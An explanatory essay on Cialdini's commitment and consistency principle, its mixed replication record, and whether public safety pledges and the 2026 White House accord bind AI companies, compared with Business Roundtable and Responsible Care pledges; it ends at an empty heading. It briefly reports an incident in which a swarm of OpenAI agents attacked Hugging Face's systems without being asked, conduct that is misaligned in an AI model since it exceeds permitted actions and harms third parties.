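# Cialdini's commitment and consistency principle and public pledges by AI lab leaders

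## What is the commitment and consistency principle, and how good is the evidence for it?

The commitment and consistency principle is the claim in social psychology that people who have taken a stand feel pressure, from themselves and from others, to act in line with it. The American psychologist Robert Cialdini popularized the idea in *Influence*, a book on persuasion that he published in 1984 and later revised. Car dealers, charities and energy-saving campaigns have used it.

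The principle has also entered the debate about artificial intelligence, because executives of AI companies have signed public statements about safety. If people find it hard to back away from what they have said publicly, signing such a statement might keep an executive, and perhaps the whole company, on a safer course. Most of these companies are *frontier AI companies*, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that a company makes without a law requiring it. A *reputational hook* is a public statement that others can hold against the speaker, who loses trust, staff, customers or political goodwill by breaking it. However, the experiments behind the principle concern individuals making small decisions, and their results vary a good deal.

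### What Cialdini claims

Cialdini begins with a study by two Canadian psychologists, which found that people at a racetrack who had just placed a bet were much more confident in their horse than people who were about to place one, although nothing about the horse had changed. He attributes this to the "personal and interpersonal pressures" people face to behave consistently once they have made a choice or taken a stand.

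The personal pressure comes from self-image. Cialdini argues that people work out what they believe partly by looking at what they have done, so someone who signs a petition for a good cause may start to see himself as a public-spirited citizen and find it hard to refuse similar requests later. He will also think of new reasons for his choice, which can support it after the original reason has gone. Car dealers exploit this by quoting a very low price, letting the customer fill in the forms and perhaps drive the car for a day, and then claiming to have found an error that removes the discount. Many customers still buy the car at the higher price.

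The interpersonal pressure to be consistent comes from reputation. People tend to see inconsistent people as fickle or two-faced and consistent people as sound. They are also quick to assume that a speaker means what he says. Cialdini cites an experiment in which Edward Jones and James Harris showed people an essay praising Fidel Castro. Even readers who knew that the writer had been assigned that side guessed that he liked Castro. This pressure could in principle restrain a speaker even if his view of himself had not changed.

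Cialdini uses "commitment" to mean taking a stand or going on record. Isenberg and Brauer (2022), in *Commitment and Consistency*, define commitments more broadly as acts that bind people to future behaviour, such as stating an intention, agreeing to a small first request or signing a public pledge. Because the term covers all of these, readers can easily mistake a finding about small favours for a finding about pledges.

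Cialdini argues that commitments are most binding when they are active, public, effortful and freely chosen. They work best in writing, he says, because a written statement is physical proof that the writer made it, can be shown to other people, and takes more work than a spoken one. His example is the camps where Chinese forces held American prisoners during the Korean War. The captors pressed prisoners to write pro-Communist statements, posted the essays around the camp and had some of them read over the camp radio. They also ran essay contests, but kept the prizes down to a few cigarettes or some fruit, so that no man could tell himself he had written only for the reward. The small prizes illustrate the importance of free choice, which Cialdini calls "more important than the other three combined". In 2007, in W. P. Carey News' *The gentle science of persuasion, part four*, he gave a shorter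 list: active, public and voluntary.

The camps illustrate the principle vividly but are weak evidence for it, because nobody assigned prisoners at random to write or to keep silent, and captivity brought many other pressures. Much of what Cialdini says about effort has the same weakness, since it relies on the initiation rites of fraternities, the US Marines and the Thonga people of southern Africa. The controlled evidence comes from experiments.

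### The founding experiments

Cialdini's main support for the power of public commitment is a 1955 study by Deutsch and Gerard, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. They gave 101 New York University students a task devised by Solomon Asch, in which each student said which of three lines matched another line in length. The right answer was easy to see, but the student also learned what other participants had chosen, and on 12 of every 18 trials the others all gave the same wrong answer. In one version, the others were accomplices who sat in the room and spoke aloud. In another, students sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, and an accomplice controlled the lights that supposedly showed the others' answers. Each student did 18 trials with the lines in view and 18 from memory, and so had 24 chances to give the same wrong answer as the others.

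Some students wrote down their own judgment before they learned what the others had chosen. One group wrote on a toy pad and wiped the pad clean after each trial. Another group wrote on a sheet of paper that they did not sign and later threw away. A third group signed their sheets and handed them to the experimenter. The table shows the average number of times, out of 24, that students went along with the wrong answer.

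| What the student did first | Behind partitions | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Wrote on a pad and erased it | 3.90 | (not run) |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Signed a sheet and handed it in | 1.38 | 2.52 |

Behind the partitions, students who had written nothing gave way about a quarter of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for students who handed in a signed sheet. Nearly half of that drop also occurred among students whose written notes were erased and never seen by anyone else. The inner pressure that Cialdini describes may explain some of this effect, but memory probably explains some too, since, as Deutsch and Gerard point out, a student who has just written down an answer cannot easily misremember it.

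Cialdini's retelling includes the pad and the signed sheet but leaves out the unsigned one. The omission is significant because students with unsigned sheets resisted just as well as those who signed, and somewhat better face to face. Deutsch and Gerard suspected the reason was that people who write something indelibly feel that others could read it, even if nobody will. That may be right, but they did not test it. The experiment supports the value of a lasting record, but gives no sign that a signature or an identified audience adds anything to it.

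The result is also limited because the students who stuck to their first judgment were right, could see that they were right, and risked only some awkwardness by holding out. In a separate part of the study, Deutsch and Gerard promised theatre tickets to the members of the five most accurate groups. Students competing for this prize, who had written nothing down, followed the others into error 12.47 times on average, more than double the figure for students with no group prize. Seven of the fifteen said they felt obligated to the group. Deutsch and Gerard did not test a signed sheet under those conditions, so nobody knows whether it would have kept students to their first judgment.

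In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser studied how a small request affects people's responses to a later, larger one. In Cialdini's account, a volunteer asked California homeowners to sign a petition for keeping the state beautiful. Two weeks later the same homeowners received a request to display a billboard about safe driving, and having signed the petition made them more willing to agree. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. It is an unusual kind of consistency, because signing a petition about scenery involves no promise about road signs. Cialdini concludes that signing changed how the homeowners saw themselves. He infers this from their behavior, and people might agree to a second civic request for other reasons.

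The low-ball, a car dealer's trick, is closer to a real promise. Cialdini and three colleagues tested it in 1978. The experimenter gets people to agree to a request, then makes it more demanding, and compares their answers with those of people who heard the full request at the start. *The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) reports the counts. In the first experiment, 18 of 34 people (53 per cent) agreed after a low-ball, against 7 of 29 (24 per cent) who heard the full request at the start. In the second it was 6 of 10 against 2 of 10, and in the third 29 of 48 against 15 of 48. More people agreed after a low-ball in all three experiments, though the groups were small.

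### How the claims have fared since

The evidence for the low-ball has held up fairly well. Burger and Caputo pooled 19 published studies, including those three. Of the 914 people who first heard better terms, whether or not they accepted them, 53.7 per cent ended up agreeing to the worse ones. Of the 835 people who heard only the worse terms, 32.6 per cent agreed. Without Cialdini's own three experiments the figures are about 53 and 33 per cent, so the effect does not depend on his laboratory. A gap of about 20 percentage points is large enough to be useful in selling cars. But the true gap may be smaller, because the search covered only published articles in English and so left out failed experiments that researchers never published.

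The evidence that free choice matters is much weaker, even though Cialdini puts great weight on it. He relies on an experiment in which Freedman told young boys that it was wrong to play with an attractive toy robot. Freedman told one group he would be angry if they disobeyed and made no threat to the other. Almost all the boys obeyed while he was out of the room. Six weeks later a different adult let them play with anything they liked, and 77 per cent of the threatened boys who picked up a toy chose the robot, against 33 per cent of the others. The difference is striking, but each group had only 22 boys, and none of them had promised anything.

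The usual laboratory test of free choice comes from research on cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's theory that people find inconsistency among their own thoughts and actions unpleasant and will change something to relieve it. Students write an essay against their own opinion, for instance in favour of higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and instructs the rest to write it. If free choice makes an act binding, the students who felt free should move further towards the position they argued. Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found this in 1983, with ten students per group and a difference of 2.4 standard deviations. That is three to five times the average that later reviewers calculated for such studies, and a difference that large from such small groups is suspicious.

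Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the test with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They improved the design, and most of the laboratories measured attitudes both before and after the essay. After arguing for something they were expected to dislike, the 1,891 students who had felt free to refuse did not differ significantly in attitude from the 1,725 who had not. Attitudes did differ between students who wrote such an essay and those who wrote about something neutral.

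So the results supported the active part of Cialdini's principle but not the voluntary part. Even the active part has another possible explanation, since people who think up arguments for a policy may find some of them persuasive. Vaidis and colleagues also note that students who write on instruction may feel some inconsistency too, which would weaken the comparison. But the older studies don't strongly support the theory either. Sleegers and colleagues (2024) describe a field full of undersized studies with little open data in *When replication fails*, a reply to comments on the replication.

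On this evidence, it is far from certain that a pledge binds an executive less if a government or an angry workforce pushed for it, at least in its effect on the executive's own attitudes.

In 2012 Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people filled in tax and insurance forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of truth at the top instead of the bottom. Governments around the world worked to apply the idea. Then Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran six studies with 5,794 people and found no benefit. Five of the seven researchers had worked on the original paper. Their closest replication of the original laboratory experiment had 1,235 participants, compared with 101 in the original. They also re-examined the 2012 field data from an insurance company and found that the two groups of drivers had odometer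 readings more than 15,000 miles apart before the experiment began, which would be very unlikely with random assignment. The journal retracted the 2012 paper on 13 September 2021, as its co-author Nina Mazar records on the *Living #100* page (2023) of Many Co-Authors, a site where researchers post notes about their joint papers.

Kristal and colleagues tested where on the form a signature should go, and they say explicitly that they cannot settle whether oaths or honour codes work. Other experimenters have compared people who pledged honesty before a task with people who did not, and several found less cheating after the pledge. But a laboratory pledge covers a short task and a small sum of money, whereas a pledge about a company's conduct has to last for years. Together with the unsigned sheets of 1955, the signing studies suggest that the signature itself has very little effect. If a pledge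 works, that is more likely because of what it says and who remembers it.

There is better support for the effect of publicity. In two low-ball experiments from 2003 that Burger and Caputo describe, the requester interrupted some participants before they could say yes aloud. Those people accepted the less favourable terms significantly less often than people who had voiced their agreement. Cialdini reports that mock juries in close cases failed to reach a verdict more often if jurors voted by show of hands than by secret ballot. He also describes an Iowa field experiment in which Michael Pallak's team asked householders to save natural gas. Families who only agreed to try used as much gas as neighbours whom nobody had contacted. Families who agreed and also learned that a newspaper would name them as public-spirited citizens had cut their use a month later. Being named was a reward as well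 as publicity, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of publicity. It does suggest that an individual promise to an interviewer may not be enough to change behaviour.

Publicity can also backfire. Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues reported in 2009 that people with an ambition tied to their identity, such as becoming a good lawyer, worked less towards it once someone else had taken note of their intention. They suggested that recognition gives people a premature sense of being what they hope to become. A person who wants others to think of him as responsible may get some of that satisfaction from the announcement alone. This differs from the low-ball, where somebody is waiting for the speaker to deliver.

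Whether people keep to an agreement seems to depend heavily on who follows up. Burger and Caputo discuss two experiments from 1981 in which one person obtained the agreement and a different person returned with the more demanding request. The low-ball effect shrank or disappeared. Much of what looks like loyalty to one's word may therefore be a feeling of obligation to the person who heard it. The most dramatic result in Cialdini's chapter fits this reading. Thomas Moriarty staged thefts of a radio on a New York beach. Only 4 of 20 bystanders tried to stop the thief, but 19 of 20 did when the owner had first asked them to watch his things. Those bystanders had made a specific promise to him minutes earlier. A statement to the general public gives the speaker no particular person to feel obliged to, unless someone takes on the job of following up.

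A 1989 study by Wang, Brownstein and Katzev, which Burger and Caputo summarise, tested whether people keep a commitment when it becomes more expensive. The researchers asked people for a total of $2 for the American Cancer Society. Among those who heard the full amount at once, 26.3 per cent gave it. The researchers asked others for a smaller sum first and, if they agreed, then asked for the rest. When the first request was for $1.50, 40.5 per cent ended up giving $2, compared with 18.9 per cent when it was for $1 and 10.8 per cent when it was for 50 cents. So the early agreement increased giving when the cost rose by a third, but it appears to have reduced giving when the cost doubled or quadrupled.

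Burger and Caputo found the same pattern in the five published studies where the cost rose by half or more, with 27.6 per cent of people agreeing after a low-ball and 35.5 per cent without one. With 312 people in all, that difference could be chance, but there was no sign of the usual advantage. All four of the published studies in which the low-ball failed had a steep increase. The researchers cannot yet say whether people suspect a trick when the price jumps or just judge the new price against the old one and find it too high.

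## Why would a public pledge by an AI executive bind the company?

An AI executive who has made a public promise could keep it because of the inner pressure to be consistent that Cialdini describes, or because he expects that breaking it would damage his reputation. The second motive doesn't depend on that inner pressure, and even a completely cynical executive would have it.

Inner pressure to keep a pledge acts only on the person who made it, so the company loses it when that person leaves. A broken pledge can hurt the company's reputation whoever runs it, but only if outsiders notice and care. Inner pressure is also less predictable than pressure from outsiders, because people can find new reasons for what they are doing. An executive who sees himself as more responsible than his rivals could decide that staying ahead of them is the responsible thing to do.

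### Who makes the argument

The case for public safety pledges comes mainly from people who work on AI policy. They base it more on planning, reputation and future regulation than on psychology, so applying Cialdini's principle to AI executives is a reconstruction of their argument.

An early advocate was Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had helped draft its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023) wanted companies to promise to stop scaling up their models at certain levels of capability until they met safety targets. He wanted governments to then make such policies compulsory, and argued that governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80 per cent of companies have committed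 themselves and the rest are charging ahead.

Hubinger also pointed out that companies can agree to the strictest conditions more easily now because those conditions would apply only to future, more powerful models. But a promise that is easy to make today can become very hard to keep once it applies, and the low-ball technique seemed to stop working when demands rose steeply. A reader who reviewed Hubinger's post at the start of 2025 thought voluntary policies were unlikely to make a company pause on its own until it was reasonably safe. Hubinger replied that his plan already included government regulation as a step.

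Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop such policies, described them in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and called them if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections in place, and it will delay the model until they are ready. For example, if a model could walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to make sure consumers could not easily get that help from it.

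Karnofsky expected these commitments to help companies plan. He quoted Anthropic's statement that its security team and others had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready in time. So a pledge may change a company through its budgets, even if nobody there worries about reputation. But Karnofsky warned readers not to expect voluntary commitments to stop companies "from racing toward large commercial opportunities" in the long run.

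Zach Stein-Perlman made an argument closer to Cialdini's. On AI Lab Watch, his website about the safety practices of AI companies, he advised companies to announce their good actions as well as take them. He wrote that an announcement makes the company more likely to follow through, earns it credit and helps persuade other companies to do the same. He did not explain why follow-through becomes more likely, and the reason could be either inner pressure or reputation. For measures that would be costly and ineffective if only one company took them, he recommended promising to act once all the other frontier AI companies give assurances that they will too.

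Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the most detailed account of how reputation works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that many recruits join because they admire some responsible practice at the company, and he asks them to tell the employers they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those employers almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media, and calls this a "race to the top". He admits that it works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

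This is a chief executive's account of his own company's good influence, and the essay includes no confirmation from a rival. It also concerns existing practices, and recruits who reward a company for doing something well would not necessarily punish it for dropping a promise, especially once they work there and own shares.

### Three pledges compared

Some public declarations are much easier to break than others. In a *statement of belief*, the speaker declares that something is true or important without promising any particular act. In a *pledge of action*, the speaker promises to do or not do something, and other people can later check whether the speaker kept the promise.

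The best-known statement of belief about AI is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Amodei later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing AI down "made little sense" in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. That view did not contradict the statement he had signed, which did not specify any measures or who should take them.

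By 12 September 2026, when he published that essay, Amodei had come to favour a slowdown. He cited AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three other leaders backed him within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

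All of these are statements of belief. The essay also contains one pledge of action, that Anthropic will admit *embedded evaluators* without waiting for its rivals. These are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access who check whether the company follows its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei also proposed common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments, but Anthropic cannot deliver either of those alone.

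Late that night David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to get rules that suit the companies) or an election-season trick.

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the term Trump prefers for AI. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) prints extracts from the text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of controls:

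1. Internal controls that monitor what the models can do and how they behave, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

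The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026).

The table sets the three pledges against the conditions that Cialdini thinks make a commitment most binding.

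| Condition | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Endorsements, 12 September 2026 | White House accord, 29 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Yes, a signature | Yes, in the leaders' own words | Yes, a signature |
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes, Trump posted it online |
| Effortful | Barely | A 3,800-word essay from Amodei, a line or two from the others | Little effort to sign, more to carry out |
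| Freely chosen | Apparently | Partly, as Congress was under pressure to act | Doubtful, with the president presiding |

Amodei's essay meets these conditions best. The accord meets them less well, but it is the easiest of the three to check, because a company either has an independent board committee or it does not. Cialdini's conditions concern how strongly a person feels bound and don't cover whether anyone else could tell if he broke his word. The accord is also narrower than it may appear, because none of its four layers limits how fast a company develops its models.

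### From the leader's words to the company's conduct

For a public statement to work as a reputational hook, several things have to happen in turn:

1. The leader speaks publicly.
2. The words are specific enough to contradict.
3. Someone notices the contradiction.
4. It costs the leader or the company something.
5. That cost reaches the people who decide.
6. It exceeds the gain from breaking the pledge.

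AI leaders' public statements are often too vague for their companies' actions to contradict. Nobody who endorsed a slower pace on 12 September said what it would be slower than, and Amodei made clear that pacing does not mean halting training. On the day of the accord, Altman told a television interviewer that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". A company could train models very quickly and still fit that description.

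If-then commitments are better in this respect, because they tie a named response to a named capability. But a company can weaken them with exceptions. Karnofsky suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause for when a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. Amodei's version of a slowdown has a similar limit, since he thinks democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. The worry about losing that lead is reasonable, but outsiders cannot easily measure it, so a company that wanted to speed up again could cite the worry without openly breaking its word.

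A broken pledge is hard to notice because much of the relevant work happens inside the company. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making a slowdown verifiable. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, doubts that they would be independent enough. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's point that banks have supervisors on site, but notes that the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators who sit beside far better paid Anthropic staff to eventually apply for jobs there, and compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. Karpf gives no example of an evaluator hiding a problem, but his argument about incentives is still strong, because an evaluator whom the company can send away has good reason to soften criticism.

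Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency, according to The News International. The agency could then act on the findings against the company's wishes.

Whether a company suffers for breaking a pledge depends on who notices. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, three-quarters of Americans said AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage, so a broken promise might anger many people. But a company that people already distrust has less trust to lose. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and that about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Oversight could help, given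 how much follow-up mattered in the low-ball experiments. But the person following up would have to want the companies to slow down or take more care, and Trump promised on the same day never to stifle the technology's growth.

Amodei's story about recruits is the best available account of how consequences reach the people who decide. A chief executive who keeps losing candidates to a rival will hear about it and can order a change. Public complaints reach decision-makers less directly, and may never affect a manager with a deadline. The accord's board committee could pass bad news upwards if its members are willing to hear it.

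The harm to the company from breaking a pledge then has to outweigh the possible gains, which are enormous. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The harm from a broken pledge is much harder to quantify. Berkowitz suggests that the sacrifice may be smaller than it looks, because the company could be choosing between historic riches and slightly less historic ones. That is more plausible if all the leading companies slow down together. A company that slows down alone could lose customers and investors to the others, which is the problem Stein-Perlman's conditional promises were meant to solve. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

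Each step depends on the ones before it, so the argument can fail even if every step is fairly likely. Suppose a leader has already spoken, and each of the other five steps has an 80 per cent chance (an invented figure) of following from the one before. The whole sequence would then happen only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This calculation probably understates the effect of a pledge in one way, since an executive may keep his word just because he fears the later steps. He may also keep it out of inner pressure, or because he already wanted to do what he pledged.

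### Objections and replies

A public statement of belief gives other people grounds to challenge a leader, even though it promises nothing and so can't be broken. Once the leaders had said that AI should slow down, Sacks could dare them to do it, and a legislator could ask why they opposed a rule that would make them. A leader who ignores such a challenge looks insincere. But he can answer that he meant the industry should slow down together, which is what Amodei proposed for everything beyond embedded evaluators.

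The person who signs a pledge is also distinct from the company. When Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei, he committed himself at most. Brockman signed the accord for OpenAI, and Pichai, not Hassabis, signed for Google. Of the four men who endorsed a slower pace, only Amodei and Musk signed the accord. A later chief executive would feel no inner pressure from a predecessor's words. Companies can partly solve this by turning a leader's words into something that outlasts him, such as a published policy, a contract with evaluators or a board committee. Amodei's wording helps, since he wrote that *Anthropic* was committing to embedded evaluators. But a company can usually change a policy it adopted voluntarily, and Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

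Political pressure is a less serious problem than Cialdini's theory implies. Basu writes that Trump "extracted" the accord from the companies, and Berkowitz thinks that putting safety first in public may have been their only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. Cialdini would expect executives who sign under such pressure to feel less committed, but the 39-laboratory replication did not support that expectation. Reputation does not depend on free choice either, because everyone can see the signature. Pressure may do more harm by producing weak promises. Executives who must sign quickly will prefer terms they can easily meet, and Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form or had previously promised to.

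Karpf's main objection is that pledges can take the place of regulation. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it is a mistake to let the AI industry shape the rules that govern it. Hubinger and Karnofsky would answer that voluntary commitments were always supposed to lead to regulation, by showing governments which measures work. The accord allows that it may make sense "to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Amodei called the accord only "a start", and in November he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. Having publicly asked for such a law, his company will find it awkward to lobby against it.

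In Washington that autumn, though, Karpf's fear looked well founded. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Mascellino notes that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research institute, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. Pledges and laws can still advance together. California passed a law on audit standards in the same month as the accord. The danger is greatest where officials who do not want to regulate can cite a pledge as their reason.

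The wish to be consistent can also hold leaders to promises of growth, which conflict with promises to slow down. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors of a possible market worth $30 trillion. Growth figures are specific and investors check them closely, so a promise of growth has most of the features that a promise to slow down lacks. Companies can soften the conflict by warning investors early. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which would make a later delay easier to defend. Altman went further and postponed OpenAI's share sale, saying that the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. But OpenAI was still seeking at least $30 billion, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, from private investors, who will also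 want growth.

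## Do public pledges bind companies in other industries?

Companies outside AI have made public pledges for decades, and studies of several of these pledges have had mostly discouraging results. Companies that signed a broad statement or joined an industry programme generally behaved no better afterwards than similar companies that had not. Targets with a number and a date appeared to do better, but nearly a third of the companies in the main study never reported the results of theirs.

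A pledge can fail through *decoupling*, in which a company publicly adopts a policy but leaves everyday practice unchanged. This can happen even when a chief executive signs in good faith, if managers' budgets and bonuses stay the same.

Even when signatories behave well, the pledge may not be the cause. Companies that pledge may already differ from those that do not, a problem known as *self-selection*. The pledge looks more effective than it is if clean companies sign because they would not have to change anything, and less effective than it is if dirty companies sign because they need the publicity. A good study therefore compares signatories with similar companies that did not sign, and checks whether the gap between them changes after the signing.

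### The Business Roundtable statement

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a new Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation. Its 1997 statement had put shareholders first, but the 181 chief executives who signed the new one committed to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well. The 2019 statement is the closest parallel to the AI statements because the executives signed it personally. It set no deadlines or targets, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the signatories kept to it.

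Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *Was the Business Roundtable Statement on Corporate Purpose Mostly for Show?*, contacted the press offices of 173 of these companies to ask who had approved signing. Of the 48 that gave a clear answer, 47 named the chief executive and one named the board. Boards usually vote on major changes, so Bebchuk and Tallarita infer that the executives did not expect the statement to bring one. Most companies gave no clear answer, but a company whose board had approved the statement would have had little reason to hide it.

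Bebchuk and Tallarita then collected more than 600 documents from the 128 American public companies that had signed. *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022) reports that within about two years, 105 of the companies updated their governance guidelines, which tell directors whose interests to serve. Only nine changed the wording about the company's purpose, and 57 kept wording that put shareholders first.

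Some shareholders tried to hold the companies to the statement. They submitted 42 proposals to 26 companies, asking them, for example, to put ordinary employees on the board or to link executives' pay to the treatment of stakeholders. The companies opposed every proposal, and 17 companies replied that they had been following the statement's principles all along. Apple told the securities regulator that its chief executive's signature "did not represent a shift in strategy".

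That reply is a problem for anyone who hopes Cialdini's principle will restrain executives. An executive who wants to be consistent can change his actions to match his words, but he can also decide that his company was already doing what he promised, which is easier when the promise is vaguer.

A company could treat its workers better without changing any guidelines or proposals, though, and Bebchuk and Tallarita had no comparison group. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) measured companies' conduct and compared 141 signatories with companies that had not signed, weighted to match the signatories in size and industry. Its main measure was federal penalties of more than $5,000, mostly for breaches of environmental, workplace safety and labour law. The signatories had broken these laws more often than their peers before signing, and did not improve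 relative to them afterwards. Their carbon emissions were no better and sometimes worse. Raghunandan and Rajgopal acknowledge that they followed the companies for only a year or two after signing, so they could have missed slower changes.

Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, came to a more favourable view. They argue that signing signals sincerity because it appeals less to executives who do not mean it, who are more likely to act against the statement later and face public shaming. They found that signatories had higher ratings than other companies for their treatment of employees, communities and the environment in 2019, and mostly kept them. By 2021, signatories' community scores had also improved more than other companies'. Their workforce scores had too, though that result was fragile, but their environmental scores had not.

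Signatories were also slightly more likely, by 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points, to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The analysis covers more than 4,000 companies and adjusts for size and industry, but not for whether a company had any business in Russia. Big multinationals were more likely to have some, and the Roundtable's members are mostly big companies.

The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories had better ratings than their peers, despite having worse legal records. In their earlier work, such ratings correlated with how much a company disclosed, not with its legal compliance or carbon emissions. Penalties are the better test of conduct because a company cannot improve its legal record by disclosing more.

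Even if Dammann and Lawrence are right, their theory is largely about self-selection. Investors learn from the signature which executives already hold certain values. An AI executive's signature may be informative in the same way, but this does not mean that signing changed anything.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in October 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and much of the public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association made every member adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

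King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how little the codes required in practice. Companies had to keep reducing their waste, but nobody told them by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the codes when King and Lenox wrote the paper, and a member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of expulsions, because it often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

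The association relied on embarrassment instead. It held thousands of meetings a year, where leading companies could identify the laggards and press them to improve. This makes Responsible Care a fair test of whether the interpersonal pressure Cialdini describes works on people who run companies.

King and Lenox tested the programme with government records of toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than the norm for their sector were more likely to be members. They found no evidence that members improved faster than other companies, and in one of the two statistical models members improved more slowly.

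Self-selection could explain the slow progress if companies joined because they had the hardest problems to fix. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. For each plant, they looked at the company's other plants for factors that made the company more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. Suppose local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has more reason to join Responsible Care, and its membership also covers its Louisiana plant, but the pressure in New Jersey does not itself make the Louisiana plant cleaner. If pollution at plants like the Louisiana one changes when their owners join for such reasons, membership is the likely cause.

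*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft covering 2,735 plants, found that membership in a self-regulation program did not, on average, reduce pollution relative to a plant's size. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7 to 9 per cent, which would cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress.

By contrast, the raw figures on their own make Responsible Care look very successful. Between 1990 and 2000, members' air pollution fell by 11.8 per cent a year relative to plant size, against 2.6 per cent for other companies.

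The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up the owner's other plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested this statistically, but it remains a strong assumption for a large chemical company. They also had to use the number of employees as a rough substitute for output. Because these studies measure pollution, they cannot show whether the codes on plant safety and emergency planning prevented accidents. The studies also describe the programme before 2002, when members did not yet need outside certification.

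### Emissions targets that fell due in 2020

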